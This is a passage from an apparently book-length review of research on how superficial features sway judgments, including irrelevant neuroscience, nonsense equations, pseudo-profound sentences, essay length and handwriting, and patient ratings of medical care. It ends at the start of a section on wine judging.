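Adding neuroscience barely changed the ratings of good explanations but raised those of circular ones, which halved the gap between them. Weisberg and colleagues also tested 22 students taking an introductory cognitive neuroscience course, who still preferred explanations with neuroscience after a term of teaching. The 48 experts did not share this preference, and they rated good explanations somewhat lower when these included the irrelevant neuroscience.

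The versions with neuroscience were longer, so readers might have been responding to length, which also affects essay marks. In 2015, Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins found that longer explanations did get higher ratings, but that neuroscience had a separate effect. In another of their experiments, people choosing between a good explanation and a circular one generally picked the good one, except when only the circular one contained neuroscience. This helps to rule out the possibility that people in the original study merely enjoyed reading about brain science and could still tell which explanation was sound.

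In four experiments with 385 students, also published in 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect. Irrelevant neuroscience appealed to students more than irrelevant material from the social sciences or prestigious hard sciences. Analytical thinkers were as susceptible as anyone else. The researchers suggested that people believe the mind should be explained in terms of the brain.

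After extending the test to other sciences, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed in 2016 that readers preferred explanations that mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, whatever the field, even when these were irrelevant. This takes a sensible habit too far. Good explanations often do work by describing what something is made of.

In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on how irrelevant neuroscience affects people's judgments. They found a modest average effect that varied widely between studies. It was stronger when people could compare versions with and without neuroscience, and when they rated their satisfaction or understanding. It was weaker for mock jurors' verdicts, so feeling that they understand more may not change what people decide.

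### Pictures of the brain

The best-known finding of this kind, that brain images make scientific reasoning seem better, has mostly failed to replicate. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles with bad arguments. One claimed that watching television must improve arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when an article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture.

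Robert Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but could not reproduce it. They ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and combined them with the original data. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) concluded that the picture had little or no influence. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found no effect in three experiments published that year. Fernandez-Duque's students were no more impressed by explanations with brain images than by the same text alone.

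The contrast with the text results makes some sense, because readers can mistake a sentence about the frontal lobe for a missing step in an argument more easily than they can a coloured picture of a brain. But nobody predicted it. For several years, scholars worried that brain scans would influence juries, and they based this worry largely on an effect that hardly existed.

### A meaningless equation

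Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers with little mathematical training were too in awe of mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They rated the quality of the research described in two real abstracts, one from evolutionary anthropology and one from sociology. He had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. The sentence described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation with undefined symbols.

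Eriksson found that people with degrees in the humanities, social sciences and other fields such as education tended to give the abstract with the equation a higher rating, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

The size of these differences is uncertain because the study had only 200 participants, spread over several fields. As in Weisberg's study, people were impressed by a subject they could not check. But this is understandable for readers who know no mathematics, because an equation in a genuine abstract usually means that the researchers built a model and a reviewer looked at it. Eriksson's participants trusted that someone had checked the equation, but he had deliberately used one that nobody had checked. They were still wrong to give credit for a model without asking how it related to the research.

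### Sentences made of buzzwords

For *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues took sentences from two websites that produced grammatical statements with no intended meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". One website recombined words from the tweets of the spiritual author Deepak Chopra, and the other strung together New Age vocabulary at random.

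In the first study, about 280 students rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average rating above 3. People who gave high ratings tended to do worse on tests of reflective thinking, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They also scored lower on verbal ability and were more likely to hold religious and paranormal beliefs. In later studies, they were more inclined to trust alternative medicine.

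Most of these correlations were between about 0.2 and 0.4 in size. At 0.3, the more reflective of two people rates the nonsense lower about 60% of the time. The tendency is real, but a high score on the nonsense scale is weak evidence about any one person.

What the scale measures is also disputed. A reader may rate nonsense highly because he cannot tell it from sense, or because he rates everything highly. One reader might give genuine proverbs an average of 4 and random sentences a 3, while another gives both a 2. The first would look more gullible on a scale made only of nonsense, even though only he can tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

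Pennycook and colleagues anticipated this problem and added well-known motivational sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain facts, such as newborn babies' need for constant attention. Reflective people gave lower ratings to the nonsense but were not similarly harsh on the sayings, so they were not just sceptical about everything. But the researchers thought a bias towards accepting statements was probably an important part of what they had measured.

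In 2018, Arvid Erlandsson and colleagues found evidence for two separate tendencies in a survey of more than a thousand Swedes. People who found meaning in nonsense also tended to find it in genuine sayings. But when the analysis included both ratings, people who rated the genuine sayings highly were more likely to give to charity, and those who rated the nonsense highly were less likely to. If the nonsense ratings measured only agreeableness, the two ratings should not have had opposite relationships with giving. A researcher studying poor detection of nonsense should therefore use the difference between the two ratings, or at least include both.

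Craig Dalton raised a more basic objection in 2016. A reader can find meaning in a sentence even if no one put it there, and some religious traditions use puzzling sayings to prompt reflection. Pennycook and colleagues replied that a sentence written without concern for truth was still bullshit, whatever a reader made of it. Both points can be right, because the question was ambiguous. Participants' instructions were to think about what each sentence might mean and then rate how profound it was, with no mention that a computer had assembled it. Someone who came up with an interesting thought this way and gave the sentence a 3 may have been rating the thought. Interviewers in the experiment by Dana and colleagues did something similar when they formed a coherent impression of a person from random answers.

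In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder* (2019), Martin Turpin and colleagues tested the effect of wording without relying on differences between people. They showed people computer-generated abstract images, some with random but deep-sounding titles such as *The Deaf Echo*. These titles made the images seem more profound, but dull ones such as *Canvas 8* did not. Because the images stayed the same, the titles must have made the difference. It is harder to say whether this was an error, since a title is part of a work of art.

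### Corporate and scientific jargon

In 2026, Shane Littrell, a psychologist at Cornell University, published a scale that measures how susceptible people are to pretentious business language. He built a generator that filled sentence patterns with fashionable business terms, and mixed its output with real quotations from company leaders. Across four studies, more than 1,000 workers judged how much business sense the statements showed.

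Workers who were impressed by the generated statements did worse on tests of analytic thinking and workplace decision-making. They also considered their own bosses more charismatic and visionary. Littrell's correlations can't show which came first. Workers who admire their boss may have learned to admire the way the boss talks. Including real quotations helps account for general agreeableness, although a quotation from a chief executive may not contain much substance either.

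How readily people accept one kind of nonsense only partly predicts how readily they accept another. In 2020, Anthony Evans, Willem Sleegers and Žan Mlakar made a scale of meaningless scientific-sounding statements. People who accepted these also tended to find New Age nonsense profound, but belief in science was more closely linked to accepting the scientific kind than the New Age kind, and this link held only for people who knew little science. Trusting scientists is reasonable, but it can mislead people who cannot tell a scientific statement from an imitation.

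Jargon can make a scientific explanation more satisfying even though it makes the explanation harder to understand. Fluency alone would predict the opposite, because text that is harder to follow should be less convincing. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo, 2025) reports this finding from nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon increased satisfaction only when the explanation was otherwise incomplete, because readers assumed that the terms they did not understand filled the gap.

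This account also fits Weisberg's results, in which adding neuroscience made circular explanations seem better but barely changed how people judged good ones. It also suggests having people try to produce an explanation themselves as a remedy. When Cruz and Lombrozo did this, people gave less credit to poor explanations with jargon and more accurately judged their own ability to explain the matter.

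## The scoring of essays

Unlike a factual question, an essay has no answer key. Its mark depends on a reader's judgment, which often can be checked only against another reader's.

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social and natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers deliberately let them grade by their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. By Dunlap's formula, two readers with that correlation would agree on which of two papers was better about 60% of the time.

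More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected a core of agreement on merit and five "schools of thought" about what to reward, so the readers disagreed partly about what good writing is. Sharing a profession did little to make readers agree, as those in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

Averaging helps with disagreement of this kind. If any two readers' grades correlate at 0.31, the average grades from two separate panels of ten would correlate at

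10 × 0.31 / (1 + 9 × 0.31) ≈ 0.82.

Averaging ten readers' scores removes only the errors that the readers don't share. If all ten gave extra credit for neat handwriting, the average would include that credit in full. Agreement between trained markers doesn't rule out shared errors either, since two markers who only counted words would agree perfectly.

### Longer essays

In March 2005 the SAT, an American college admission test, gained a 25-minute essay. Two readers each scored it from 1 to 6, for a total of 2 to 12. Winerip (2005) reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* that Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard about the essay at a conference and suspected that longer ones scored higher. Perelman told Connecticut Public (2005) that when he looked through sample essays, he realised he could score them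 before reading them. According to Salon (2005), he reviewed more than 50 samples released by the College Board, which runs the test. He claimed that someone marking by length alone would be "right over 90 percent of the time".

The College Board's own researchers, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, then examined 2,820 essays from the first three test dates. Their paper, *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. The average essay had 290 words, and an extra 82 words (one standard deviation) went with about one more point. Shorter essays could still score high, and one of 220 words received an 11.

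Kobrin and colleagues concluded that the correlation was far lower than Perelman had claimed, and noted that he had looked at a small number of essays used to train markers. The two results may be closer than they seem. Suppose the training samples were spread evenly over the six marks, to illustrate each one. Their scores would then vary about twice as much as those of real candidates. If the relation between length and score is a straight line, a correlation of 0.62 among candidates would become

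2 × 0.62 / √(1 − 0.62² + 2² × 0.62²) ≈ 0.85

among the samples. This is range restriction in reverse.

Even 0.62 is a strong correlation, but it could arise in several ways. Skilled writers may write more in 25 minutes, and a developed argument takes more words. Students who care more about the result may keep writing until time runs out. Or markers may reward length itself, in which case a student could gain marks by repeating a point.

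The College Board's figures weakly suggest that markers gave length a little too much credit. The writing section also had 49 multiple-choice questions, where length could not affect the score. The published correlations imply that among students with the same essay score, those who wrote more did very slightly worse on these questions (a partial correlation of about −0.06). Too much credit for length would produce this pattern, because a long essay would need less skill to reach a given score. But the correlation is tiny, and multiple-choice questions may miss skills that an essay shows.

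Students also believed that reaching the second page of the answer sheet helped. Essays that did so averaged 7.4 points, against 5.3 for the others. Adjusting for word count removed most of that gap, but 0.7 points remained. Large handwriting may have impressed some markers by making essays look longer, and it may also be easier to read.

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, had better information about students' ability. They used 2,389 essays that German and Swiss secondary school students had written in English in 30 minutes and that trained professionals had marked. They also measured the students' English through school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own opinion of their writing. Students with better English tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Students' English ability and background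 together explained 38% of the variation in marks, and adding essay length raised this to 62%.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that markers reward length beyond what ability justifies. None of the researchers' measures directly tested how well a student could argue in writing, so length may have been a proxy for that skill.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays from the same collection. Fleckenstein and colleagues chose short, medium and long essays to which the professionals had given the same marks. The trainees gave the shorter ones higher marks, especially among weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 5 and long ones 1.49. Perhaps they marked long, weak essays down for containing more mistakes. But if the professionals had overrated length, a long essay with a mark of 2 was worse than a short one with the same mark, and the trainees were right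 to mark it lower. The study cannot show which group was biased, because it used the professionals' marks as the standard for judging the trainees'.

Kobrin and colleagues proposed a better-controlled test, in which markers score essays that share a topic and examples and differ only in length. The test would be most informative with three versions of each essay: the original, one padded with repetition, and one that uses the same number of extra words to develop the argument. Markers who reward only the developed version are judging substance, while those who reward both additions equally are responding to length.

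That experiment would not show whether long essays tend to come from better writers. Researchers could find out by comparing the length of students' timed essays with the quality of work they later write without a time limit. To measure the role of effort, they could offer a random half of the students a reward for a high score and see whether those students wrote more.

### Handwriting and print

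Handwriting is much easier to vary than length, because a researcher can copy out the same essay neatly and badly. In a 1927 experiment, James had teachers mark four compositions twice, two months apart, and swapped the good and poor handwriting in between. The neater versions scored nine points higher. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined experiments of this type on handwriting, spelling, grammar and print. The last column of the table shows where an essay at the 50th percentile would end up if scores followed a bell curve.

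| Change to the same essay | Experiments | Effect in standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting, school students | 5 | −1.03 | 15th |
| Poor handwriting, college students | 4 | −0.39 | 35th |
| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 29th |
| Typed instead of handwritten | 7 | −0.48 | 32nd |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 35th |

The figure for school students is one of the largest effects of style on any kind of rating, but it comes from experiments that compared handwriting of very different legibility. In several of them, the good handwriting scored about 90 out of 100 for legibility and the poor handwriting about 30, a wider gap than between most pairs of classmates. The markers also had no training in how to score the essays, so the results may not apply to professional examiners.

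Bad handwriting can lower a mark in different ways. In 1929 Sheppard suggested that a marker might give up partway through, or glance at the page and award whatever grade the student seemed to deserve. A marker might also read the whole essay and think less of it because of the handwriting. In the first two cases, the marker doesn't take in the substance, so a typed copy should solve the problem.

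Typed copies of essays received lower marks than the handwritten originals, even though the copies kept every error and most of the markers were trained. If fluency raised marks, the typed copies should have scored higher, because print is easier to read. In an unpublished 1990 study that Graham and colleagues describe, markers said they preferred handwritten essays. They seemed to sympathise with the writer, give the benefit of the doubt where a passage was hard to read, and expect more polish from a typed page. Mistakes may also be easier to spot in print. If so, the typed essays were marked more accurately, because handwriting had hidden some of the faults.

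### Spelling, vocabulary and the rest of the mark

Spelling is part of the substance in a test of written English, so a marker should deduct something for mistakes, but in a history exam it is mostly style. In many of the spelling and grammar experiments in the meta-analysis, markers were asked to grade content, and errors lowered those marks too.

Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, tested this spillover with 51 trainee teachers. Each marked four essays, written by learners of English, on whether technology makes people less independent. The researchers prepared two versions of every essay, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other with seven. They based these rates on strong and weak essays by real students. The trainees gave each essay an overall mark and seven separate marks for qualities such as paragraph organisation,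 support for arguments, grammar and vocabulary. The extra errors lowered almost all of these marks.

This halo effect is harder to excuse than the one in interviews, where an employer has to guess how a candidate will work. A marker can read the argument and need not infer its quality from the spelling. But arguments are difficult to judge. *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment* (Trüb, Möller and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 trainee teachers' marks with those of two experts and found correlations between 0.34 and 0.60, depending on the quality they were judging. The trainees judged vocabulary, spelling and grammar more accurately than coherence or level of detail. A marker who isn't sure whether an essay is coherent may rely on features that are easier to see.

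In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned some trainees that spelling errors could distort their other marks, and the distortion shrank. The trainees could evidently judge the other qualities more independently than they did at first. A specific warning like this may work better than the general reminders that failed to weaken the link between grades and student ratings.

Good vocabulary can also raise an essay's marks for other qualities. Cristina Vögelin and her colleagues changed how varied and sophisticated the vocabulary was in four argumentative essays, then had 37 trainee teachers in Switzerland mark them. Essays with richer vocabulary received higher marks for overall quality, for grammar, and for the introduction and conclusion. Because variety and sophistication changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them raised the marks. In her other studies, the quality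 of an essay's organisation also strongly affected marks for other qualities.

### Needlessly long words

Replacing words with longer ones can lower readers' ratings of an essay. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus for the most complex version, and every third one for a middle version. Stanford students each read one excerpt and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the middle versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1.

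The thesaurus substitutions may simply have made the writing worse because the new words didn't quite fit. To avoid this problem, Oppenheimer ran another experiment with two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Readers of the more complex translation thought the author less intelligent, whether or not they knew he was Descartes. Translators differ in skill too, so Oppenheimer also used a thesaurus to replace the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. Ill-fitting words should have hurt this text as well, but readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for the original.

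The statistical evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer presents it. He describes the main result of each of the first two experiments as significant, but the test values he prints correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for the dissertation experiment is almost exactly 0.05. All three results point in the same direction, so they are more convincing together than any one is alone.

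Oppenheimer attributes the results to fluency. In a fourth experiment, an ugly, hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of the author, although the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test. In a fifth, with 27 participants, text from a printer low on toner raised the ratings, supposedly because readers could see why it was hard to read and overcorrected. Other findings about hard-to-read print have replicated poorly, so neither result strongly supports the explanation.

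These experiments are compatible with Vögelin's because her markers were assessing learners of English, for whom a wide vocabulary is an achievement, while Oppenheimer's readers were judging the intelligence of applicants and scholars. Oppenheimer also cites research in which students who used more long words in class assignments had higher SAT scores and exam grades. Long words can therefore be a valid sign of ability when writers use them naturally, but can still count against a writer who adds them for effect.

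### What coaching changes

In Oppenheimer's survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that many of these students lowered their readers' opinion of them by doing so.

Padding is probably a safer way to raise a score. If length alone caused the higher SAT scores, 80 extra words would have added about a point out of 12. The true gain is likely smaller, because some of the correlation between length and score reflects ability. Graders had little time to notice repetition. They were told to read each essay once, in two to three minutes, according to a newspaper passage quoted in *The New and Not So Improved SAT* (Richardson, 2005).

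Coaching can also make length a worse guide to ability. Suppose two equally good students would each write 290 words, and a tutor teaches one of them to add 80 words of filler. A marker who rewards length will give the tutored student a higher score. If every student learned the trick, nobody would gain an advantage, but all would have practised writing badly. Perelman feared this effect on teaching more than the unfairness of the scores, and the National Council of Teachers of English shared his concern.

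Critics made a similar complaint about the five-paragraph essay, a school formula usually made up of an introduction, three supporting points and a conclusion. SAT essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 7.5 for four paragraphs, 6.7 for three and 5.6 for one, but they were also longer. When Kobrin and colleagues adjusted for word count, the number of paragraphs made very little difference, and essays with five did not score significantly higher than those with three. They had not recorded which essays followed the formula, so their figures can't show whether markers rewarded it. They warned against using the results to redesign test preparation.

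The formula may also teach something useful. Nunnally, in 1991, valued it as a way to learn the basics of composition, but thought students should ask what ideas supported their thesis, not what *three* ideas did. A student who would otherwise write one shapeless paragraph may argue better with a formula, and a higher mark would then reflect better writing. Researchers could test this by teaching the formula to a random half of a group of students, then having markers who don't know who learned it score both a timed essay and a longer piece that doesn't suit the formula. If the training improved only the timed essay, it would have taught students little about writing beyond how to do well on the test.

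## Patient satisfaction and the quality of care

Patients see only part of their own treatment, unlike essay markers, who can read the whole essay. A patient knows whether anyone explained her new tablets, but probably not whether they were the right ones. In the United States, patients' ratings still affect hospitals' income and, in some health plans, doctors' pay.

### What the surveys ask

Patients receive HCAHPS, the main American hospital survey, after they leave hospital. Most of the questions ask about *experience*, such as how often nurses explained things in a way the patient could understand, but one asks patients to rate the hospital from 0 to 10. Researchers usually call this kind of overall judgment *satisfaction*, although Manary, Boulding and colleagues (2013), in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes*, found that none of the questionnaires they examined used the word.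 *Technical quality* is whether staff gave the right treatment, which researchers judge from medical records or outcomes such as deaths.

Style should affect reports of experience less than it affects an overall rating. A charming nurse who never mentions side effects ought to score well on courtesy and badly on side effects. National results suggest that patients make this distinction. In 2017, 86% said nurses always treated them with courtesy and respect, but only 53% said staff always described the possible side effects of a new medicine clearly, according to *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the survey. A halo effect could still raise the charming nurse's score for explaining things, because patients judge for themselves what counts as clear.

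### Ratings and medical records

Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, studied 236 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health. They assessed the technical quality of each patient's care over 13 months against 207 measures for 22 conditions, mostly using medical records. Patients who reported better communication rated their care higher overall, but these ratings were not significantly related to technical quality.

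A study of this size would probably have detected a correlation of 0.3 but could easily have missed one of 0.1. The average rating was 9 out of 10, which left little room for excellent care to score higher than mediocre care. RAND (2006), the research institute that led the study, stressed that these patients received only 55% of the recommended care. That figure is worrying, but it does not by itself show that the ratings were wrong, because the survey did not define how much recommended care merits a 9.

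In *Patients' own assessments of quality of primary care compared with objective records* (2006), Rao, Clarke and colleagues used patients' ratings of technical quality itself, surveying 3,487 people aged 65 or over at 18 general practices in England. The correlation between a practice's average rating and its records was 0.30 for controlling high blood pressure, 0.22 for monitoring it and −0.05 for flu vaccination. As in the multisection studies of teaching, the large number of raters is misleading, because the comparison has only 18 data points, one per practice. All three 95% confidence intervals ran from well below zero to above 0.4. Patients' ratings could be worthless as a guide to technical quality, or they could predict it about as well as a structured job interview predicts job performance.

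### Satisfied patients and mortality

The best-known evidence against patient ratings comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who each took part for two years. Its satisfaction score combined a 0-to-10 rating of care with four questions about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time. The score was therefore based mostly on what patients reported experiencing rather than on how satisfied they were.

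The table compares the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit the next year | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission the next year | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
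| Total health spending the next year | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs the next year | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death during follow-up | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

The last row covers 36,428 people, of whom 1,396 died over an average of 3.9 years. The two middle quarters for satisfaction had almost the same risk of death as the least satisfied quarter, so the risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction.

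Fenton and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may get more of the tests and treatments they ask for, some of which do more harm than good. This is hard to accept as the main explanation for the extra deaths. The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death, which means about 0.9 extra deaths per 100 people over the 3.9 years. They also had about one extra person per 100 admitted to hospital in a year, or roughly four over the same period. If unnecessary hospital treatment caused the extra deaths, it would have killed about one in four of the extra people admitted, or about one in twenty at the low end of the confidence interval for mortality. Extra drugs may have caused some of the deaths, but spending on drugs was only 9% higher.

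Fenton and colleagues considered whether illness could explain the result. Seriously ill people see their doctors more often, may come to depend on them and rate them differently, and are more likely to die however good their care is. But the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health on average, and when the researchers excluded the sickest patients, the excess risk of death rose from 26% to 44%.

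But the researchers could adjust only for what the survey recorded. Their count of chronic diseases covered eight conditions but left out cancer. Someone having chemotherapy may get a lot of attention from doctors and still have a high risk of dying. Adjusting for earlier spending and prescriptions would only partly solve this problem. The study's figures also hint at the pattern that the objection predicts. After the researchers accounted for other measures of health, people who called their health poor were more likely to be in the most satisfied quarter than those who called it excellent. The spending result also depends heavily on adjustment, because the raw averages for the most and least satisfied quarters differed by less than 2%.

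In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) analysed data from the same survey. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to mortality. This result fits the objection well, since doctors have good reason to spend longer with someone who is gravely ill.

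Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of patients moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year. Manary and colleagues objected that Fenton's team had counted deaths long after patients answered the questions. These are reasons to doubt that one year's score measures a patient's later care, but they don't explain the higher mortality well, because this kind of noise usually makes a link harder to detect instead of creating one.

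### Hospitals with better ratings

Studies that compare hospitals tend to support patient ratings as a measure of quality. Manary and colleagues cite two of their own, one linking higher patient satisfaction to fewer deaths in hospital after a heart attack and the other linking it to fewer readmissions within 30 days. They also cite work by Ashish Jha and colleagues, who found that hospitals with more satisfied patients followed treatment guidelines more closely. A study by Tsai and colleagues, described in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, also points the other way from Fenton's result on spending. It found that Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient for major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings.

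The wider literature is also mostly positive. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety* (Doyle and colleagues, 2013) summarised 55 studies. Better experience generally went with better health, safer care and closer adherence to treatment, but there was less evidence of a link with technical quality. Some of the health outcomes were patients' own ratings of their health, so cheerful patients could have rated both their care and their health more highly.

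More recent work has not clarified the relationship much. In 2026, Picker's *New systematic review explores link between patient experience and patient safety* reported on 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023. The links between experience and safety were positive overall but inconsistent. Picker is a charity that runs patient surveys, so it has a stake in the answer, as many defenders of student ratings did.

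The hospital studies don't show that good communication saves lives. A hospital with enough nurses may both answer the call button quickly and notice sooner when a patient gets worse. Patients may also give higher ratings because they are recovering well. Manary and colleagues reject this explanation because the link between ratings and outcomes remained after they adjusted for how closely staff followed guidelines. But recovery depends on much more than guidelines, so the adjustment doesn't rule out the explanation.

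### How both results can hold

Fenton's team compared individual patients, while the studies above mostly compared hospitals. The link between ratings and deaths can be positive at one level and negative at the other. Suppose two hospitals each treat equal numbers of mildly and very ill patients, and the very ill get more attention and give ratings one point higher. Each cell gives the average rating and the share of patients who die.

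| Hospital | Mildly ill | Very ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 8, 1% | 9, 9% | 8.5, 5% |
| Badly run | 7, 3% | 8, 11% | 7.5, 7% |

Within each of the two hospitals, patients who give higher ratings die more often. The hospital with the higher average rating still has fewer deaths, because both hospitals treat the same mix of patients and averaging cancels the effect of illness. A family choosing between them would therefore be right to go by the average ratings.

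The surveys also differ in what they cover. HCAHPS asks about one recent hospital stay, and about nurses as well as doctors. Manary and colleagues report that, of eight aspects of a stay, communication with nurses was the most closely linked to overall satisfaction, while communication with doctors came fifth. Patients in Fenton's study had to summarise a year of visits, and four of the five questions were about how providers communicated.

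Chang's result is also compatible with the hospital studies. A patient who understands what her tablets are for is more likely to take them properly, which could improve her health without changing the record of what the doctor prescribed. If so, communication is part of the substance of care, and patients are well placed to judge it. Ron Hays, one of Chang's co-authors, evidently saw no contradiction, since he also helped write Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a review that links better patient experience with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals.

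### Antibiotics for coughs and colds

Ratings are most likely to mislead when patients want something that won't help them. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Antibiotics can also have side effects, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. A doctor who prescribes them anyway can please the patient who rates the visit, just as a teacher who gives high grades can please the students who rate the course.

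In 2018, Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic published a study of 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, with 85 doctors. About 66% of the visits ended with a prescription for antibiotics. According to Healthcare Dive, 91% of patients who got antibiotics gave the top rating, compared with 86% of those who got another medicine and 72% of those who got no prescription. Since other medicines were associated with most of the same increase in top ratings, patients may partly have been rewarding doctors for prescribing something.

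The researchers did not assign the prescriptions at random. Doctors who prescribe nothing may also be more abrupt, and some of the infections may have needed antibiotics. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) dealt with the second problem by including only visits for bronchitis and upper respiratory infections in which the patient had no other condition that might call for antibiotics. They analysed 47,695 rated visits at a company that trained its staff to explain why a patient did not need antibiotics. Only 15% of the visits ended with an antibiotic.

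| Result of the visit | Top rating, Martinez and colleagues | Top rating, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |
| Another medicine | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

The order is the same, but the gap between an antibiotic and no prescription shrank from 19 percentage points to about 5. A doctor at this company who replaced other medicines with antibiotics could expect to gain about two points. Chance alone would typically move the score of a doctor with 100 ratings by at least that much. The training may explain the smaller gap, but Kambam and colleagues could not show this because they had no comparison group without training. They also studied a later period and a narrower set of illnesses.

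A longer visit may partly make up for not getting a prescription. *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (CIDRAP, 2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine visits in which longer visits went with higher ratings only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic. Every six extra seconds raised the odds of a top rating by 3%, or by about a third per minute. In Kambam's data, however, an extra minute raised the odds by only 3%, and the effect was similar with and without a prescription. Paediatricians in the children's study prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still received better ratings.

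Doctors may also overestimate how many patients will mind not getting antibiotics. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of adults with a cough in several countries, found that only those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them. Overall, 95% of patients were satisfied, and clinicians were barely better than chance at identifying those who were not. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to protect a rating may therefore be giving them to a patient who would have been satisfied without them.

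Prescribing still varies widely with the setting. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026) compared visits at 694 American clinics. Children received antibiotics in 34.6% of telemedicine visits and 46.8% of in-person visits, and those seen by telemedicine did not need more follow-up visits. A study like this could show whether doctors who prescribed less received lower ratings, but the researchers looked only at treatment.

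### The pain questions

Opioids raise a similar problem with higher stakes, because they relieve pain but can cause addiction. According to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017*, the HCAHPS survey used to include questions about whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The answers affected Medicare's payments to hospitals, and doctors objected that this pressured them to prescribe opioids.

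The government responded in stages:

1. In November 2016, CMS (2016) removed the pain questions from the payment formula.
2. CMS then replaced them with questions about communication, such as how often staff talked with patients about how to treat their pain. CMS's *Justification for changes to the Pain Management questions in the HCAHPS Survey* cites concerns about overprescribing and ambiguous wording.
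3. In 2018, CMS proposed dropping the new questions as well, out of an "abundance of caution", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*.
4. Congress required their removal in an opioid law passed that autumn, and CMS took them out of the survey for patients discharged from October 2019.

The second step replaced questions about a result patients wanted with questions about what staff did. A doctor could score well on the new questions by discussing alternatives to opioids, so they gave much less reason to overprescribe than the old ones. Removing the new questions as well is therefore harder to justify.

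In 2016, CMS said there was "no empirical evidence" that the pain questions affected prescribing, but removed them from the formula to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel. The precaution was defensible given the danger of opioids, but CMS itself considered pain control an appropriate part of care, and the survey no longer shows which hospitals neglect it.

The change may also have removed less of the pressure than Congress intended. Manary and colleagues report that pain management had the second-closest link with overall satisfaction. The survey still asks patients to rate the hospital from 0 to 10, and a patient in severe pain can express her displeasure there. CMS could have learned how much the pain questions mattered by first removing them from the payment formula for a random half of hospitals and comparing how many opioids each half prescribed.

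## Wine judging

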